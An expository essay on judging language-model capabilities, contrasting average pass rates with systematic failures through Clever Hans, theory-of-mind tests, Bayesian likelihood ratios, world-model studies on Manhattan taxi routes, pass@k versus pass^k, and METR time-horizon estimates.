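# Outlier failures and average success rates in judging whether a model has a capability

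## What a pass rate measures and what a capability is

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Researchers find out what a model can do mostly by testing it and calculating the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 97 per cent of a set of arithmetic questions correctly, but gets one of them wrong every time a tester changes a detail that shouldn't matter to anyone who can add. From the score alone, most readers would conclude that the model can do arithmetic. Psychologists and AI researchers have given different answers about whether the score or the repeated failure is the better guide to what the model can do, and their disagreement depends on what such a score measures.

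### From test items to a pass rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, which researchers call items, and a method for marking the answers. A typical example is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions from more than 100 subjects, each with a known answer that is easy to check, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Testers put every question to a model and mark each answer right or wrong. The pass rate is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. At launch, OpenAI's model o1 had the highest pass rate, 8.3 per cent. Newer models have scored many times that.

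A pass rate measures how one model did on one set of items. People also treat it as evidence of how the model would do on a larger range of questions. Like a pollster who surveys a thousand people to learn about a country, they use a sample because nobody has time to ask every question. This inference holds only if the items resemble the rest of the range and the model reached its right answers in a way that would also work on the rest.

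Neither condition can be assumed. Humanity's Last Exam rejected any submitted question that existing models answered correctly. Of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, about 13,000 passed this filter, and expert review cut these to 2,500. The low scores at launch therefore partly reflect the filter, and an exam that looked equally difficult but lacked it would have produced higher scores. As for the second condition, an examiner who has watched a student solve forty equations can be fairly confident that the student will solve the forty-first, because long experience with students supports that guess. Experience with language models is short, and some of it counts against making the same guess about them.

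### Performance, capability and two kinds of wrong answer

A model's performance is what it did on a particular test, while its capability is what it is able to do across a stated range of tasks. Performance can overstate or understate capability. For example, a learner who has rehearsed the examiner's usual route may pass a driving test but be helpless on any other road, while a driver with twenty years' experience may fail from nerves.

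Language models have their own rehearsed routes. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, describe tests of whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on such a test by answering yes whenever the two sentences share words. Once testers remove that pattern from the items, the model's score may drop to the level of guessing. The earlier score was a correct record of performance, and the mistake lay in taking it for a capability to judge what follows from what. (Linguists have long drawn a related line between "competence" and "performance", but Mahowald and colleagues use "competence" in a different sense.)

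Wrong answers also differ in kind. Suppose a shop assistant adds up 200 bills by hand and gets two of them wrong. If the two bills have nothing in common, and the assistant gets both right on a second attempt, the errors are slips, which are occasional wrong answers that do not recur in any pattern. If the two are the only bills with a discount, and the assistant gets them wrong again on the second and third attempts, the errors are a systematic failure, which is a wrong answer that recurs when someone tries the same item again or tries items altered in the same way. The pass rate is 99 per cent in both cases, but a sensible shopkeeper would let the assistant carry on in the first case and keep them away from discounted bills in the second.

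The percentage cannot distinguish the two assistants because it reflects only how many answers were wrong. To tell a slip from a systematic failure, someone has to retry the questions the assistants got wrong.

### Clever Hans

The horse Hans is the classic case of a high pass rate without the capability it seemed to show. In the first years of the twentieth century, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans daily in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the demonstrations in *Clever Hans*. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, or by nodding or shaking his head. Asked to add two fifths and one half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. Asked for the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also told the time, gave calendar dates, and spelled German words using a numbered table of letters. Experienced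 educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14, and the zoologist K. Möbius declared in print that the horse could count.

Hans's admirers also knew that he did badly when the questioner did not know the answer. They said that such a sensitive animal noticed the questioner's ignorance and lost respect for him. Hans was also moody and stubborn, which could explain almost any wrong answer.

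Pfungst designed an experiment around this known weakness. In a canvas tent that kept out the crowd, he tested Hans both with questions whose answers the questioner knew and with questions whose answers he did not. To test addition, for instance, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the test when both men knew both numbers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue or the strange surroundings could not explain the failures, and he ran enough trials to make chance an unlikely explanation.

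| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals on cards | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word in a row | all 14 | none of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | every trial | no trial |

Across all the series, Hans was right 90 to 100 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10 per cent of the time when the questioner did not. Pooling the addition trials gives 32 correct out of 62, or 52 per cent. That average is far from his success rate in either condition, and a different mix of trials could have moved it almost anywhere between 10 and 94 per cent.

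To find out what the horse was using, Pfungst fitted large blinders, 15 centimetres square, and compared trials in which Hans could see the questioner with trials in which he could not. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the 56 trials with the questioner in view and in 6 per cent (two trials) of the 35 without. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been much less clear, because in 39 of the 108 Pfungst could not be sure whether the horse had peered round the edge. Hans was right in 72 per cent of these doubtful trials. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight of the questioner would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signs, and Pfungst reports that several observers had made this mistake.

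The signs were tiny movements of the head. After asking a question, the questioner bent slightly forward without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Hans answered just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all, even silently. Pfungst concluded that the horse could not read, count or calculate. Hans's successes were instead evidence of a remarkable ability to read human posture.

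Von Osten raged at the horse when it failed the first tests with blinders, but by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as ever.

### The dispute over single failures

Hans is an easy case because he failed throughout one experimental condition and Pfungst found the cause. With language models, the evidence often starts as a few odd wrong answers alongside a very high score, and people disagree about how to interpret it.

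In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman argued that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates". He had found that a model that passed tests based on stories about mistaken beliefs failed after small changes to the stories. He argued that such a failure can show that the model never learned the general method. His claim was about tests of intuitive psychology, the everyday reasoning people use to work out what others want and believe, so applying it to every benchmark needs a separate argument.

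Mahowald and colleagues name "excessive reliance on single examples" as a particular danger in judging what models can do. They favour systematic benchmarks because any science, they write, needs multiple observations to establish that a finding generalises and that others can reproduce it. Single examples keep a smaller role, to illustrate a phenomenon or prompt a closer look. By this standard, a user who tries fifty questions and publishes the one absurd reply has shown very little, and so has a company that publishes the one brilliant reply. Mahowald and colleagues blame poor evaluation for a good deal of overclaiming about models.

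The two positions are closer than their slogans make them look. Like Ullman, Mahowald and colleagues hold that a model's failure to generalise beyond the surface form of a question may indicate that it works by a mechanism unlike a person's. Ullman also cites an earlier version of their paper in support of caution about models. Distinguishing a single example from a systematic failure removes much of the apparent conflict. As Mahowald and colleagues insist, it takes several observations to establish that a failure recurs. How much a recurring failure should count is a separate question, and giving every benchmark item equal weight settles it in favour of the average, usually without argument.

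### Jagged intelligence

When Ullman wrote, models were weak enough that a sceptic could expect to find failures on most kinds of task. By late 2026, the contrast between a single model's successes and its failures was much sharper. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, lists AI achievements including gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. It then shows that frontier models still miss questions such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of these elementary questions correctly when asked once.

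Kelly and colleagues built their items from seed questions, and kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, so its error rate of a few per cent doesn't estimate how often a model fails ordinary simple questions. It does show that top-ranked models have these weak spots.

Many people call this unevenness "jagged intelligence", a term that Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced in a social-media post on 25 July 2024. His example was a model that solves complex mathematical problems but gives the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. A contributor to a linguists' mailing list, who quotes the post, suspects that Karpathy had in mind an earlier paper on AI's "jagged technological frontier". Karpathy also wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express, that people's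 knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. If he is right about the contrast, the examiner's confidence about the forty-first equation depends on a correlation that holds in people but may not hold in models, and a model's high score on hard questions is weaker evidence about easy ones than a student's would be.

The Indian Express also reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. This memorable failure is the sort of single example that Mahowald and colleagues warn about, because we can't tell from it how often each chatbot gave that answer or whether similar questions produced the same mistake.

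Karpathy has since added a caution about such stories. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he pointed out in 2026 that many people judge AI by the silly mistakes of free, outdated models, while others use the strongest paid systems for programming and research, and that the two groups talk past each other. The Decoder links the models' uneven performance to training. Developers can reward a model automatically where a program can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and progress has been fastest there. A foolish answer from a free voice assistant is poor evidence about the best model its maker sells, so anyone comparing such a failure with a pass rate must first check that both came from the same model.

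## Why one systematic failure can outweigh many successes

Once a tester has confirmed that a pass rate and a failure come from the same model, and that the failure recurs, they still have to decide how much the failure should count against the successes. Ullman argued for giving the failure more weight than the average success rate, and illustrated this with multiplication.

### The multiplication example

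Suppose someone claims that a machine has learned to multiply, while others suspect that it has only memorised pairs of questions and answers. The machine gets 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is a little over 99 per cent, but Ullman thinks it would be wrong to report this as 99 per cent success at multiplication, because a machine with a general method could use it on larger numbers too.

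The 100 successes are weak evidence that the machine can multiply, because a machine with a small stored table of the 100 products from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9 would also get them right. More questions of the same kind can't show whether the machine is multiplying or looking up answers. But 213 × 261 can, because the general method gives 55,593 and the table has no entry for it.

A wrong answer alone is not enough to outweigh many correct ones. The question must test the claimed capability. If a machine's maker claims only that it can answer times-table questions, failing on 213 × 261 doesn't count against that claim. Memorisation must also be a plausible explanation for the correct answers. Finally, the wrong answer must not be a slip, and the answer key must be correct.

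The example also has a weakness, because 213 × 261 is harder than 3 × 7. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products and some addition. If a machine with a general method got 2 per cent of its one-digit products wrong, it would get about 17 per cent of such questions wrong from those errors alone. A cleaner test uses an altered item, which is an existing item changed in a way that should not trouble anyone who has the capability, such as asking for "seven threes" instead of 3 × 7.

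### The example in probabilities

How much a failure should change the tester's view depends on how probable that failure was under each explanation. In an invented example, a model with a general method fails 2 per cent of all items, familiar or altered. A model with a narrow method also fails 2 per cent of familiar items, but it fails 95 per cent of altered ones. Before testing, the tester puts the odds at 10 to 1 in favour of the general method.

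The tester updates the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the model gets 98 of 100 familiar items right. This result is equally probable under the narrow and general methods, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 10 to 1, as they would after a thousand more familiar items.

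Then the tester tries one altered item, and the model gets it wrong. The probability of that was 0.95 under the narrow method and 0.02 under the general one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5 in favour of the narrow method, which turns odds of 10 to 1 for the general method into 4.75 to 1 against it. The tester's confidence in the general method falls from 91 to 17 per cent, while the pooled score is still 97 per cent (98 out of 101).

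A correct answer to the altered item would also have been informative. Its likelihood ratio would have been 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6 in favour of the general method, raising the odds from 10:1 to 196:1. Ullman's slogan is about failures, but in this calculation the altered item matters more than the other hundred whether the answer is right or wrong, because it is the only item for which the two explanations predict different results.

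### When the failure counts for less

The calculation left out a third explanation for the failure, that the item itself is flawed. The change may have made the question ambiguous, or the answer key may be wrong. Suppose that one altered item in ten is flawed, and that even a model with a general method has a 95 per cent chance of being marked wrong on a flawed item.

| Explanation | Weight before the test | Probability of a wrong mark | Weight × probability | Share afterwards (rounded) |
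|---|---|---|---|---|
| General method, sound item | 9 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 9% |
| General method, flawed item | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 46% |
| Narrow method | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 46% |

The failure no longer settles the question, because the odds are about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the general method. Repeating the item won't help, since a flawed item produces a wrong mark every time, but checking it for flaws will. If checking cut the rate of flawed items from one in ten to one in a hundred, the same wrong answer would leave odds of about 3 to 1 against the general method. Flawed items are a practical worry. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) acknowledges that people also do worse on some of the altered stories that Ullman used.

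The 5 per cent figure is also questionable. It assumes a model that fails almost all altered items, as a machine with a small lookup table would. Many capabilities are partial, so a model may get half or most of the altered items right. The next table keeps the general method's slip rate at 2 per cent and the starting odds at 10 to 1, and varies the rival method's success rate on altered items.

| Rival method's success on altered items | Likelihood ratio of one wrong answer | Odds afterwards |
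|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 4.75 to 1 against the general method |
| 50% | 25 | 2.5 to 1 against |
| 80% | 10 | even |
| 90% | 5 | 2 to 1 in favour |
| 95% | 2.5 | 4 to 1 in favour |

If the rival explanation is that the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on altered items, one wrong answer only makes the two explanations equally likely. A batch of altered items gives stronger evidence. If the model gets 4 out of 20 wrong, and the items are independent of one another, that result is about 390 times more probable under the 80 per cent explanation than if the model has the general method. A single failure is therefore the strongest evidence when the suspected alternative is something like memorising, which predicts near-total failure outside the familiar items. Where a capability fades gradually, the tester needs a pass rate for the altered items alone.

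### Kosinski's dilemma

Teachers and psychologists usually draw conclusions about a child's abilities from a few questions. Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) gave language models 40 false-belief tasks, which psychologists use to test whether someone can tell what a person with mistaken or missing information will believe. Ullman summarises the finding as success at about the level of nine-year-old children. A later version with stricter scoring, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), found that ChatGPT-4 performed at the level of six-year-olds.

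In Ullman's paraphrase, Kosinski argued that such results leave two options. If the tests are valid, models that pass them have theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. If the models don't have it, psychologists must rethink the tests they have been giving to children. Ullman reports that Kosinski accepted the first option.

Ullman rejects the choice. He argues that the tests can be good tests of children and a machine that passes them can still be suspect, because people judge minds partly by what probably produced the answers. A child has encountered far less language than a language model has, and there is reason to think that a child's mind has a different structure. In terms of the calculation, the likelihood ratio of a pass depends on the test-taker as well as the test. It is high for a child because hardly any rival explanation predicts a pass. It is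 lower for a model that has processed enormous amounts of text, including stories much like the test, because at least one rival explanation predicts a pass well.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the point with the mirror test for self-recognition. Psychologists put a red mark on the forehead of a child or an animal and show it a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, they take that as a sign that it recognises itself. An engineer who knew this could program a robot to pass the test by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. That wouldn't show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

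### Block's machine

Ullman's answer draws on an argument in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined a machine that could hold a typed conversation for an hour. The number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite, so in principle a large team of programmers could list every one in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by writing what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. After each remark from the human, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the conversation so far, picks one at random, and types the next sentence from it.

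Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything for the full hour. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer would have thought of every clever remark it made. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but an onlooker can't learn anything from them about his own skill.

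Block thought that Martians who behaved like people but processed information by quite different means would still be intelligent. His reasoning excludes one kind of process without requiring any other. Another critic, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, and that Block was wrong to locate it in the processing.

We can judge a model that fails altered items without settling this dispute. Block's machine does nothing within its hour that reveals its lack of intelligence, so he needs the strong thesis that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and only one be intelligent. The machine in the multiplication example behaves differently from someone who can multiply, and the right question reveals the difference.

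Intelligence also differs from capability. A table with a million entries can hold every product of two whole numbers below 1,000, including 213 × 261 = 55,593. The table has the capability to multiply over that range, and it would be enough for a user who only needed those products. How a system gets its answers matters to a tester mainly because it helps predict the answers to untested questions.

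### The sceptical starting assumption

Ullman also writes that testers should presume strongly that a model lacks theory of mind, because people see minds everywhere, much as they see faces in clouds, and are likely to see one in a fluent machine. He still believes that computers could in principle reproduce any human mental ability.

If the starting odds are 10 to 1 against the general method, the wrong answer from the earlier calculation moves them to 475 to 1 against. A correct answer would move them to about 2 to 1 in favour. A sceptic and an optimist who agree about the likelihood ratios can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same result, and they will need results from more altered items before they agree.

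There are good reasons to use this assumption sparingly. People's tendency to see minds too readily affects someone who chats with a model far more than someone who marks its answers against a key. It would be odd to apply the assumption unchanged outside theory of mind, to a kind of task where similar models have already done well on altered items. Strong scepticism can also produce a conclusion that seems to come from the failure. If the tester was already 91 per cent sure that the model lacked the capability, a report that it "probably lacks" the capability depends little on the test.

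A harder problem arises if models start to pass. Ullman holds that one could consistently deny that a future model had theory of mind even if it passed the classic tests and various alterations of them. That is logically true, but a tester who lets a wrong answer to an altered item lower the odds of theory of mind by a factor of 47.5 must, on the same figures, let a right answer raise them by a factor of 19.6. Enough right answers will then overturn any starting odds short of certainty. The sceptic can reply that the model may have met the altered items in training, which would lower the 19.6, but can't reasonably say that no answer would count.

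### Potemkin understanding

How sceptical to be depends partly on how often models correctly answer questions that would convince an examiner that a person understands a concept, but then fail at things that person could do. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

Mancoridis and colleagues first explain why short exams work on people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few of them, and they do so consistently. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions that rule out all the usual misunderstandings. The researchers call the smallest such set a keystone.

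Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a way of sorting every relevant example into valid or invalid. They call a set of examples a keystone if any interpretation people may hold that sorts the whole set correctly must also sort every other relevant example correctly. This guarantee covers only interpretations that people may hold, so a model with a different one may get the whole keystone right and still go wrong on other examples. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages in the story about Potemkin.

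The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2 per cent correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept in three ways: to judge whether an example was an instance of it, to produce an instance under given constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or did not qualify.

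The models got 40 per cent of both the production tasks and the editing tasks wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 0.55 for the judging tasks, on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models got about 28 per cent of those wrong. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

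Such a case looks more like inconsistency than a settled wrong idea, and a further experiment supports that reading. The researchers asked nine models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge what they had produced. On average, the judgment did not match what the model had been asked to produce about 11 per cent of the time. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and under 2 per cent for the reasoning model o3-mini.

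A definition may be too weak a keystone. Many students can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it, and Mancoridis and colleagues give a similar example. They responded with a simulation in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass the keystone. This improved later performance only modestly. But they measured later performance by whether the model got ten further questions all right, and a model with a 90 per cent chance of answering each one correctly would get all ten right only about a third of the time.

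They also consider whether people would fail the same tasks, and give examples of mistakes that they judge no person who understood the concept would make. Scores from people on the same tasks would have been stronger evidence, especially for the psychological biases, where the examples were online posts and the right answer depended on expert opinion.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The experiment still supports the conclusion that a correct definition was much weaker evidence about these models than examiners usually take it to be about people. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model's pass rate on an exam can still predict how it will do on more questions from the same exam, but it may not predict how the model will do on a different kind of task.

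### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Testers can rarely check whether a failure on altered items comes from a narrow method, because nobody has a full description of the method a large model uses. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a check in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by choosing a subject with a known answer. They trained small models from scratch on Manhattan routes based on taxi ride records, and compared what the models had learned with the real street map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

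Each route was a starting point, a destination and a string of directions such as north or east. The models learned to predict the next direction and never saw the map. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. Given pairs of places that were new to them, the models produced a valid route 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal.

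Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to show why legal moves prove little. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

In the altered task, the researchers added detours by replacing some of the model's choices with random legal turns, using a fixed probability at each turn. They made sure the destination could still be reached, so a driver who knew the streets would find another route.

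| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | Valid routes, model that learned from shortest routes | Valid routes, model that learned from random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The model handled detours worse than the 69 per cent success rate in the second row suggests. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. If the test routes were similar in length, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in about a third of them, and the model failed on 31 per cent. In that case, most of its successes must have been on routes without detours, and a detour was usually enough to make it fail.

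To see what the models had learned, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that their routes implied, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. The map from the random-walks model contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. The researchers then took correct routes and inserted random errors at the same rate as the model's. The map from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. Because the error rates were equal, only the pattern of the errors could explain the difference, so the model's errors weren't random.

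That distorted map came from the random-walks model, which handled detours best but did poorly on a different test. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations from both. The random-walks model failed to do this in about half of the cases, and the shortest-routes model did far worse. Success with detours had ruled out one kind of narrow method but not others.

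Evidence from inside the network was also inconclusive. The researchers could identify the current intersection from the shortest-routes model's internal activity 91 per cent of the time, yet the same model could barely navigate once detours became common.

These were small, purpose-built models, but Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models tested on seating puzzles for three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. Two different sets of clues can also leave the same arrangements possible, and GPT-4 should then have accepted the same further clues after either set. It scored 0.21 out of 1 on this measure.

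Later work has qualified the taxi result. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a rerun with 48-layer networks of about the same total size as the original 12-layer shortest-routes model. The extra depth improved performance substantially. The researchers also changed the test so that no route required longer planning than the training routes, because a model with a sound map might still fail by planning badly. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from poor planning, and the original result doesn't show that such networks are unable to learn a map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same benchmark to find impossible or broken routes that single-step predictions don't reveal.

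### A puzzle one move from its solution

In a still simpler case, published in September 2026, Aatish Bhatia's *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* describes a small model trained on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia, who trained the model, found that it failed on only two of 3,000 new random boards. Memorising can't explain this, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

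Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from its solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also lost when he gave it a board that was already solved. The model had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

The model failed because of its training data. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of its solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. For the same reason, a longer test on random boards would hardly ever have exposed the problem. Bhatia estimates that someone drawing one random board per second would take about eight thousand years to draw one of the boards the model failed on.

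If Bhatia had claimed only that his model solves randomly scrambled boards, 99.9 per cent would be a fair summary and the two easy boards would hardly matter. But failing a board that a six-year-old could finish would be a strong reason to withdraw a claim that the model knows how to solve the 15 puzzle.

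## Stating the claim that a failure would count against

The two claims about Bhatia's model, that it solves randomly scrambled boards and that it knows how to solve the puzzle, differ in which boards they cover. Claims about a model can also differ in how often it has to succeed and how it has to reach its answers, so the same failure can refute one claim but not another. Anyone who wants to know what a failure shows has to write down the claim first.

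### Four claims about one model

In an invented example, a company uses a model to count the days between two dates on each of its invoices. The company checks 200 invoices from the past four years, none covering more than three months, and the model gets 194 right, or 97 per cent. The six periods it gets wrong are the only ones that contain 29 February. Each wrong answer is one day short, and the model repeats it when asked again.

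Someone who says that this model can count the days between two dates might mean only that it can do so at least once. A single success proves that, as long as it wasn't a lucky guess, and the company has 194 successes. The leap-day errors don't count against this claim, and no number of failures could strictly refute it, because the next attempt might succeed.

A more common meaning is that the model usually gets the answer right. The evidence for that is the pass rate on a sample that resembles the intended distribution, the range of inputs the claim is meant to cover. A pass rate of 97 per cent is good evidence that the model usually gets the company's invoices right, but the same six errors would be alarming for a hotel that wants to bill its guests for the last week of February 2028.

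The speaker might also mean that the model gets the answer right every time, even with small variations such as moving an invoice from February 2027 to February 2028. The errors refute this claim, and one would have been enough if the answer key was correct. Successes can make the claim more probable but can't prove it, since an untried variation may still cause a failure.

Finally, the speaker might mean that the model uses a general method that works for any pair of dates. The errors count against this, but they don't show that the model has memorised its answers. A model that counts days properly but lacks the leap-year rule would make the same mistakes. The company could ask about dates in the 1860s or the 2350s, where memorised answers would be little help, or a researcher could look for signs of the calculation inside the network.

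Technical papers include different parts of this list in their definitions of a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance that is well above a baseline and withstands minor rewording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's reliable capability only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a chosen threshold. By that definition, the invoice model is capable on some pairs of dates and incapable on others, and there is no single verdict about dates in general. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for stable patterns across groups of similar items and treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The company could diagnose a weakness because six errors all involved a leap day.

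### One attempt, several attempts, every attempt

Three related measures express how often a model succeeds. Let p be its chance of success on one attempt, and assume that attempts are independent. The last column gives the value of each measure for four attempts when p is 90 per cent.

| Measure | Chance of success on | Formula | p = 0.9, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | one attempt | p | 90% |
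| pass@k | at least one of k attempts | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 1 − 0.1^4 = 99.99% |
| pass^k | all of k attempts | p^k | 0.9^4 = 65.61% |

Pass@k is 1 minus the probability that all k attempts fail. The model has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each attempt, so it has a one in 10,000 chance of failing four times in a row and a 99.99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The same model therefore either almost always succeeds or fails about a third of the time, depending on what counts as success. A programmer who asks for four versions of a function, tests each and keeps one that passes can rely on the 99.99 per cent figure. A shop that lets the model handle four refunds in a row unchecked needs all four to be right, so the 65.61 per cent figure applies, and some benchmarks now report pass^k for this reason. Over ten refunds the figure falls to 35 per cent, and a shop that wanted a 90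 per cent chance of ten correct refunds would need a model that got about 99 per cent of single refunds right.

The invoice model's attempts aren't independent. It is always right on 97 per cent of the invoices and always wrong on the rest, so its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 97 per cent. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of being right on each attempt would have the same pass@1, but its pass^4 would be 88.5 per cent and its pass@4 almost 100. A wide gap between pass@k and pass^k suggests that the errors are slips. If the two are close but below 100 per cent, the model is failing the same items each time.

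### The same question in other words

Repeating an item word for word can't show whether the model depends on the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence with questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They had a model write several paraphrases of each question, discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. They then gave every version to 13 models, turning off the randomness in how the models pick words so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

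For each model, they calculated the share of questions it answered correctly in at least one wording and the share it answered correctly in every wording. These resemble pass@k and pass^k, except that the attempts are different wordings rather than repeats of the same wording. The results below are for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The Qwen figures come from a separate comparison in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

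| Model | Original wording | Average over all wordings | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

GPT-4.1's average hardly changed when the questions were reworded, even though it got 27 per cent of them (85.7 minus 58.5) right in some wordings and not in others. The average changed little because, for each question a paraphrase caused it to miss, it tended to newly get another right.

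Even so, GPT-4.1's answers were far from random. If each wording had been an independent attempt with a 73.7 per cent chance of success, the share of questions it answered correctly every time would have fallen to 22 per cent after just five wordings. It actually answered 58.5 per cent correctly every time, so it must have been able to answer many of the questions reliably.

Some of the gap may come from bad paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 98 per cent of the TruthfulQA pairs they examined, but if 2 per cent of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had eight, about 15 per cent of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. When Faghih and colleagues applied stricter checks to one of the mathematical benchmarks, the gap remained. The results also depend on the number of wordings, because adding one can only raise the share of questions answered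 correctly at least once and lower the share answered correctly every time. Comparing such figures across studies therefore requires knowing how many wordings each used.

### How much success a claim requires

A claim that a model "usually" succeeds needs to specify a success rate, and the choice of rate can greatly change the verdict. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. It then gives models the same tasks and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people needed.

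In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours and 49 minutes. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimate was 27 minutes. Someone who says the model can do half a day's work and someone who wouldn't trust it with an hour's work could both be reading these estimates correctly.

The curve also shows how little a single failure may tell us. On METR's type of curve, a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, those two figures imply that the model fails about 37 per cent of two-hour tasks. One more such failure is consistent with a claim of 50 per cent success at that length, while a claim of 80 per cent was already wrong without it. Extending the curve to a 99 per cent success rate gives a task length of about seven seconds. That is too far from most of the measured tasks to take literally, but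 it is a reason not to treat a 50 per cent figure as a promise of near-perfect work.

### When the capability is dangerous

A company choosing an assistant for its customers wants to know how often it will fail. For a government assessing whether a model could help someone break into a power station's computers, even a low success rate may be too high. If a model finds a working attack in 5 per cent of its attempts, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of getting at least one. A single observed success refutes the claim that the model can't find an attack, even if the other 99 attempts fail.

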